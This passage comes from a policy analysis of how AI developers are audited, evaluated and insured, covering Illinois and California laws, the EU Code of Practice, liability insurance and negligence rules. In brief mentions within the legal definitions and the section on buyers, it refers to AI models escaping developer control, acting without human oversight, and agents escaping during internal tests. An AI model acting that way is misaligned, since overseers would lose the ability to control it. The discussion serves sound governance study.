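4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

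The audit mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but the company chooses most of the details. For example, if a company promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that it ran the tests. But the auditor could still find that a company complied even if it set its danger threshold too high for any model to reach.

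An Illinois audit must check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which OpenAI's recent agreements with outside evaluators don't do. The audit fills that gap, though it is less ambitious than judging whether the company is safe. The attack on Hugging Face showed that including internal use also matters.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than systemic risk. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A faulty update that made thousands of customer-service agents approve bad refunds would probably not qualify, however much it cost.

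Redactions may limit what the audits reveal. The developer makes them, although it must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. State officials can ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer redact that copy as well, so they may have to judge a company from the parts of an audit that it chose to show them. Requiring developers to give the Attorney General the full report would be a simple improvement, especially since the law already exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

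The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens can't sue under the law. Companies will probably care more about the embarrassment of failing an audit than about the fine.

### External evaluators in the European Union

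The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, but it doesn't require an outsider to do it. Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests.

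A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, with respect to the risk in question, as a suitable model that has already been assessed. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

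The exception for similar models avoids repeated work on minor updates, but it relies on the developer to judge whether the models are similar. Developers could often end up using the exception for failed searches for an evaluator, because qualified evaluators are scarce. This exception also gives developers little reason to help new evaluators start. A developer that had to delay its release until it found an evaluator would have a much stronger interest in paying to train them.

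The EU can also examine a model without waiting for its developer to choose an evaluator. A scientific panel of independent experts, which the European Commission appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then require information from the developer and evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. The panel doesn't routinely test every model, but it complements outside evaluation by letting experts who don't depend on a developer's contract report risks.

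### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In June 2026 two members of the US Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. The draft creates no legal duties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and would require large frontier developers to retain one twice a year.

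These IVOs would judge whether a developer complied with the law and whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. A developer with a weak framework could therefore fail even if it followed that framework perfectly. The center would review the results, publish combined findings and discipline IVOs that broke the rules. It could also refer cases to the Attorney General.

Anthropic proposed a similar plan the same month. It would let evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, with few limits beyond protecting confidential information. They could also say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. This is better than the Illinois arrangement, in which the company publishes the auditor's report and decides what to redact. OpenAI also supports federal assessments, and said in a company blog post reported by CIO Dive that California's laws could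 help establish the rules for a national system.

A federal law wouldn't necessarily replace Illinois's audit requirement. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document, but only if the federal rules include independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary. A company that never hired an outside auditor would not break any law.

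| Law or proposal | Who needs an assessment | Who carries it out | What the assessor checks | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | An IVO that the state designates | Risks of an AI system, using the IVO's methods | The state's criteria for IVOs, but no required findings about companies |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, though the law regulates audits that other state laws may require | A registered auditor | Controls needed to comply with state law | Details of the auditor |
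| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | An outside firm that the developer hires | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | A qualified external evaluator | Systemic risks from the model | A summary of the developer's report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
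| Draft Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers, twice a year | A federally licensed IVO | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | Combined findings from many audits |

### The argument over private verifiers

Supporters of private verification argue that legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported SB 813 because rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall below Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and the law would not cover them until legislators changed it. An IVO could revise its tests within weeks.

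Private verifiers can also pay higher salaries than most government offices and specialise in particular risks. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813, arguing that seven people couldn't understand AI in every field, including medicine, finance and transport. It wanted established standards organisations to do the work instead, but its objection also supports licensing several specialised verifiers.

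SB 813 lets each applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) propose its own methods. Competition between methods could reduce the danger of relying on a single flawed test, because one IVO might notice a danger that another missed.

Developers can also look for the verifier whose method is easiest to pass. Suppose three honest verifiers use different tests, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a particular unsafe model. If the errors are independent and the developer can try all three in private, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Different methods help the public only if it can see all the results. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish every audit report they receive under its law, though a developer might still dismiss an auditor before the report is finished.

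The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that verifiers would compete by lowering their standards, as credit-rating agencies did. This risk depends on why a developer wants the assessment. A developer that volunteers for an audit to reassure a sceptical customer needs an auditor the customer trusts, but one that needs a report to satisfy a law, or a certificate to block a lawsuit, may prefer the most lenient firm that qualifies. Licensing auditors is therefore most valuable where audits are compulsory. Illinois requires audits, but no agency there approves auditors in advance or can strike them off a register.

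All of these laws are meant to limit the influence of money. California and Illinois forbid fees that depend on the outcome, and California can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest or misrepresentation. But none of the state laws stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The proposed federal clearinghouse would address this more directly by assigning auditors to developers. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm. The final law doesn't list such harm among the grounds for removal, though the agency could treat it as evidence of incompetence.

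A shortage of qualified firms makes it harder for regulators to punish lenient auditors. If only four firms can audit a frontier developer, a regulator may hesitate to remove one, because that would cut the supply by a quarter. In opposing AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Their members might have to pay for audits, which gives them a reason to take this view, but Fathom, which wanted the business, also thought that few bodies would qualify. Illinois's ban on financial interests may shrink the pool further. For example, it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty, an Accenture subsidiary, from auditing Anthropic.

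Auditors also have no settled criteria for a good frontier audit. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed those standards for questions such as whether a company had recorded its sales correctly. AB 1405 calls for recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed could at least show readers how much evidence an audit is based on, but none of the state laws requires auditors to use them.

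Auditors will find it hard to develop good methods without companies to audit, which is a reason for states not to wait until such criteria exist. Anthropic made this argument in 2024, writing that the way to learn what works is to try a testing regime and collect evidence. Illinois will provide some of that evidence from 2028, because its auditors must describe their methods in reports that developers publish. California's registry doesn't have to open until a year later, so its agency will have time to see which methods found real problems.

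## Why companies adopt guidance without a legal duty

Most companies that build or use AI have no legal duty to follow the guidance that evaluators and standards bodies publish. A company that sells refund chatbots might still limit how much the chatbots can refund because its insurer requires it, because airlines won't buy the product otherwise, or because its lawyers don't want to defend the lack of a limit in court.

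### What an insurer can demand

The most direct way for an insurer to get companies to adopt a particular control is to refuse to cover those that lack it. Cyber insurers do this to companies that don't require a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

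An insurer can also estimate what a control is worth and offer a discount to companies that adopt it. If a chatbot has a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million loss, and a payment limit would halve that chance, the limit would save the insurer $50,000 a year on average. A $40,000 annual discount would still leave the insurer better off, and the company would have a reason to adopt the limit if doing so cost less than $40,000 a year.

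The discount makes sense only if the insurer can check that the limit exists and works. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how often a system makes errors, in effect auditing the technology. Carrier Management (2026) describes an approach in which the insurer assesses each model separately, including its version, its foundation model, and what the customer uses it for.

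Finally, an insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy, for example by switching the limit off. This threat deters only companies that think about it beforehand, and refusing to pay may leave victims with less money.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance also gives a company a reason to be less careful, because the insurer will pay for much of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if companies were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard.

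| Condition | More likely to lower risk | More likely to achieve little or raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders | Frequent product faults that customers already punish |
| Size of policy | Above about $100 million, which gets the insurer's close attention | Many small policies, each too cheap to justify an inspection |
| Type of insurer | A mutual, which its policyholders own, or a specialist in one industry | A subsidiary of the company it insures |
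| Competition | One insurer that keeps the benefits of its safety research | Rivals that copy each other's research and undercut each other's prices |
| Liability law | Clear rules that make companies pay for harm even if they were careful | Unclear rules that make lawyers a better investment than safeguards |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Studies of pollution insurance fit the first condition fairly well. Insurance sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse, but it reduced the risk of catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks. A study of US car insurance separated the effect of monitoring from the tendency of careful drivers to volunteer for it. Safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount, and they became about 30% safer when monitored.

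The case for clear liability is weaker. In a shorter essay, Trout credits insurers' engineers with much of a 50% fall in workplace injuries between 1926 and 1945, after US laws had made employers liable for such injuries. But those laws dated from the 1910s, and factories changed in many other ways over the period. A specialist insurer was also covering the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for harm to outsiders before the accident there. Trout concedes that sceptics have a point about this case, since nobody can say how many accidents the insurer had prevented.

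When a risk is new, insurers usually start with small policies that have many exclusions, then adjust their prices as claims come in. This is sensible for small losses such as mistaken refunds, but an insurer can't learn about catastrophes this way if the first claim could ruin it. Insurers therefore tend to leave such markets, as many did with terrorism after 2001, and governments have had to intervene to bring them back.

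Insurers can also make customers less safe if winning lawsuits costs less than preventing accidents. For example, cyber insurers' lawyers have kept findings about a breach from the victim. Trout sees disclosure laws as part of the remedy, because a company that has to reveal its failures gains less from hiding the evidence.

A central worry for the sceptics Schwarcz and Wolff is that even an honest insurer may be unable to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that crude premiums based on a company's size and the scale of its deployments would still discourage reckless growth. He is probably right, but a premium that ignores safeguards gives a developer no reason to adopt them.

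### An insurer that the developers own

Trout doesn't expect insurers to cover AI catastrophes voluntarily. He wants a law requiring a few frontier developers to each carry perhaps $2 billion or more in insurance against specific catastrophes, including biological attacks and critical infrastructure failures. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive isn't independent enough to restrain the parent.

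Ordinary insurers probably couldn't meet this demand. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% typically for cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He would prefer developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that they own together. If they didn't, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, which would cost developers more.

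NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, covers only members of INPO and bases its premiums partly on INPO's inspections. An AI mutual could work similarly, with inspection teams made up of its own specialists and some engineers on loan from its members. A Google engineer might help inspect OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's premium would depend partly on what the team found. The members would elect the board, and no single developer would control it.

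Shared losses would be only part of the reason to be strict. From 1975, US law made nuclear operators share the cost of a very large accident, but they would have paid only after it happened. They started inspecting each other only after Three Mile Island, when they had seen one company's accident turn the public against all of them. The regulator's power also mattered. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by leaking damaging information about the company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

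An AI mutual would be harder to run than one for power companies. American power companies mostly served different regions, so an inspector from another plant had little reason to steal secrets or sabotage a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers. There are also so few of them that a small majority, such as three members out of five, could agree to go easy on everyone. Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle because a 1945 statute shields insurers from much of it, though the mutual still couldn't arbitrarily shut out a developer.

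Five members are also too few to spread the risk. If each paid $100 million a year for $2 billion of cover, a single full claim would use up four years of everyone's premiums. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such risks, and values the mutual mainly because it would have a strong motive to study and inspect its members. The plan should therefore be judged on whether those inspections would be honest.

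### The market in 2026

Insurers call cover "silent" when an ordinary policy doesn't mention AI but may still pay for losses that AI causes. More than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in silent cover, according to AIUC research reported by PYMNTS. In practice, insurers mostly haven't charged for this risk, and many haven't noticed it. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous.

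Silent cover still has gaps. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* notes that technology liability policies are meant for companies that supply AI tools, not for those that use them. If an airline's refund chatbot makes a mistake, the company that made the chatbot may therefore be covered while the airline is not.

Insurers are now narrowing this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, released two main forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains that form CG 40 47 removes cover for both bodily injury and harms such as defamation, while CG 40 48 leaves bodily injury covered. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much broader exclusion, for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

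Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The count may overstate how common exclusions are, because an insurer that files the same one in every state may appear 49 times. State regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusion. The law firm Fenwick warns that customers may also lose cover in less obvious ways, such as through a changed definition or a new question on the application form.

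An insurance exclusion can make a company more careful, since the company has to pay for its own mistakes. This works for a large airline that can afford to pay. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it had to pay has less reason to change, and neither firm gets an insurer's inspections or advice.

A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. CSIS reports limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, while Anthropic agreed to pay a single $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the billions of dollars of cover the largest developers want isn't available anywhere.

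The new policies can also be narrower than they look. Some cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Even developers can't fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so an insurer could try to apply that exclusion to almost any such model.

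RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) compared AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It describes a fragmented market in which some insurers exclude AI, some amend their policies, some cover it explicitly and others don't mention it. The lawsuits and the incidents mostly involved different harms, so an insurer that studied only lawsuits would get a poor picture of what goes wrong. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several types of insurance. The filings it studied come from the "admitted" market, where state regulators review policy wording. Insurance for unusual risks often appears first outside that market, so the filings probably understate how much explicit AI cover is available.

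AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani responded to the charge that warnings about silent cover are meant to sell AI insurance by saying that fear of legal liability had held back large companies' use of AI, and that businesses "cannot adopt AI unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed", PYMNTS reports. His response explains why customers might want a policy, but it doesn't answer the charge. The exclusion filings are a better answer, because insurers that mainly sell ordinary policies would be unlikely to ask to exclude a risk they considered trivial. Sceptics can point to Allianz's finding that confirmed AI claims are not yet among the main causes of commercial losses. AIUC's 90% figure can't settle the matter, because it is a share and doesn't show the size of the total exposure.

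### What buyers can achieve

CSIS says business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance, but it gives no data on how often this happens. Trout likewise calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want to sell to large companies. If both are right, suppliers have more reason to meet insurers' demands, because losing their cover would also lose them business customers.

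Buyers seem worried about AI. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of concerns about errors, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. These figures explain why a supplier might pay for a certificate, but they don't show that suppliers became safer to get one. Microsoft and Zendesk, for example, may already have had most of the controls that the Cloud Security Alliance's AI scheme requires.

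Nobody appears to have published a study of whether procurement rules or certificates change how AI developers behave. Researchers could do one by testing the products of a large buyer's suppliers before and after the buyer began to require a certificate. They would also need to test products from similar companies that didn't sell to that buyer, because AI products are changing quickly even without such a requirement.

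The economist Benjamin Edelman found that, on the early web, sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. An AI certificate could attract untrustworthy companies in the same way if buyers checked for the logo but not the test results.

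Buyers also care mostly about failures that would hurt them. An airline will notice if its chatbot invents refunds, and it can switch suppliers. It has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether agents might escape during the developer's internal tests. Even if it asked, it would have little leverage, because three providers handle most enterprise use and no single airline matters much to any of them.

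Governments may be an exception, because they are supposed to care about harm to everyone. Trout and colleagues want them to recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules. A defence ministry or health service could refuse to buy from a developer that hadn't let an independent assessor examine its internal use of models. This would give developers a reason to address risks that ordinary buyers ignore, provided the agency was willing to go without the product.

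### How guidance becomes evidence in court

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is harmed as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

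A $50,000 safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point saves $100,000 in expected loss (0.01 × $10 million). That is twice its cost, so leaving it out may be negligent. If it cut the chance by only 0.4 percentage points, it would save $40,000, less than its cost, and leaving it out would look reasonable. The court's decision can therefore depend on a small difference in probability that neither side knows exactly. Published tests of similar safeguards give the court better evidence than the two sides' guesses.

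Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly. According to Trout, they mostly compare a company's conduct with its industry's best practices, and published guidance is one way to identify those practices. Suppose a bank sets no limit on its AI agent's payments, and the agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster. The customer's lawyer could cite a standard from the previous year that recommends such limits. This would be evidence that people in the industry knew of the danger and that a practical precaution existed.

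The bank could reply that the standard was meant for a different kind of agent, that hardly anyone followed it, or that another safeguard served the same purpose. The customer would also have to show that a limit would have prevented the loss. So ignoring guidance doesn't automatically make a company negligent. California's SB 813 gives certain audits a similar status.

A company that follows common practice can still be held liable. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. An AI company that copied its competitors' weak safeguards could lose a lawsuit for the same reason, especially if an independent body had already recommended better ones.

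This gives companies some reason to follow voluntary guidance, but it can also lead them to resist it. If courts judge a company by its industry's usual practice, every company in the industry gains when that practice stays lax. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry might share this interest. It would help the worst companies meet the usual standard, but might not want to raise that standard. He therefore prefers strict liability for AI catastrophes, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The developer would then have a reason to buy the $50,000 safeguard whether or not anyone else used it.

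American courts are still deciding which rules apply to AI. In *Artificial intelligence on trial*, Loughran and Jones describe a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, who alleges that chatbots made by Character Technologies were responsible for her son's suicide. The company argued that product liability law didn't apply because a chatbot is a service. The court disagreed, because Garcia's claims concerned alleged design defects, such as the lack of age verification. The ruling let her case continue but didn't decide whether the design was defective. Earlier guidance that recommended age checks could help a claimant like Garcia argue that a safer design was available.

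### When the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

All of this assumes that the company can pay for the harm it causes. A company that can't is called "judgment-proof". Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers could ever cover for one company, and thought a bill that size could bankrupt Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. By May 2026 Anthropic's valuation was about 16 times as high, so it could probably raise the money now, unless the disaster scared investors away. It might still be unable to pay for damage in the hundreds of billions.

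A hypothetical developer has $50 billion to lose and a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance.

| Who saves money | The most they can lose | Expected saving per year from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $500 million |
| The developer | $50 billion | $50 million |
| An insurer with a $2 billion policy | $2 billion | $2 million |
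| An insurer with a $20 billion policy | $20 billion | $20 million |

Under Hand's formula, the developer should buy the safeguard, since it saves society five times what it costs. But the developer would save only half the cost. Even the largest policy wouldn't cover the difference, because the insurer could afford a discount of at most $20 million. Buyers wouldn't cover it either if most of the victims had never used the product.

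Other developers might have a stronger motive than the insurer. If a disaster at one company would reduce its competitors' value by $400 billion, the safeguard would save them $400 million a year on average. This motive is the best argument for Trout's mutual, which would let competitors inspect the company and insist on the safeguard. Their motive would be much weaker if they expected the government to rescue the industry or hoped to take over the failed company's customers. They might also all underestimate the danger, since they build similar systems and hire from the same small group of people.

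Trout has also proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for the risks that private insurers can't cover. In this example, a charge equal to the expected harm would start at $1 billion a year and fall to $500 million if the developer bought the safeguard. The developer would have ample reason to buy it before anything went wrong. But someone would have to estimate the 0.2% probability, and a tenfold error would either add billions of dollars to the charge or make it too small to affect the developer's decision.

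Compensation and the threat of a lawsuit would be of little use against a disaster that threatened humanity's survival. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer could cover such a disaster, though he expects precautions against lesser catastrophes to make it less likely too. A developer that disagreed with its assessors about the risk could still ignore their advice, unless a law gave someone the power to stop it.
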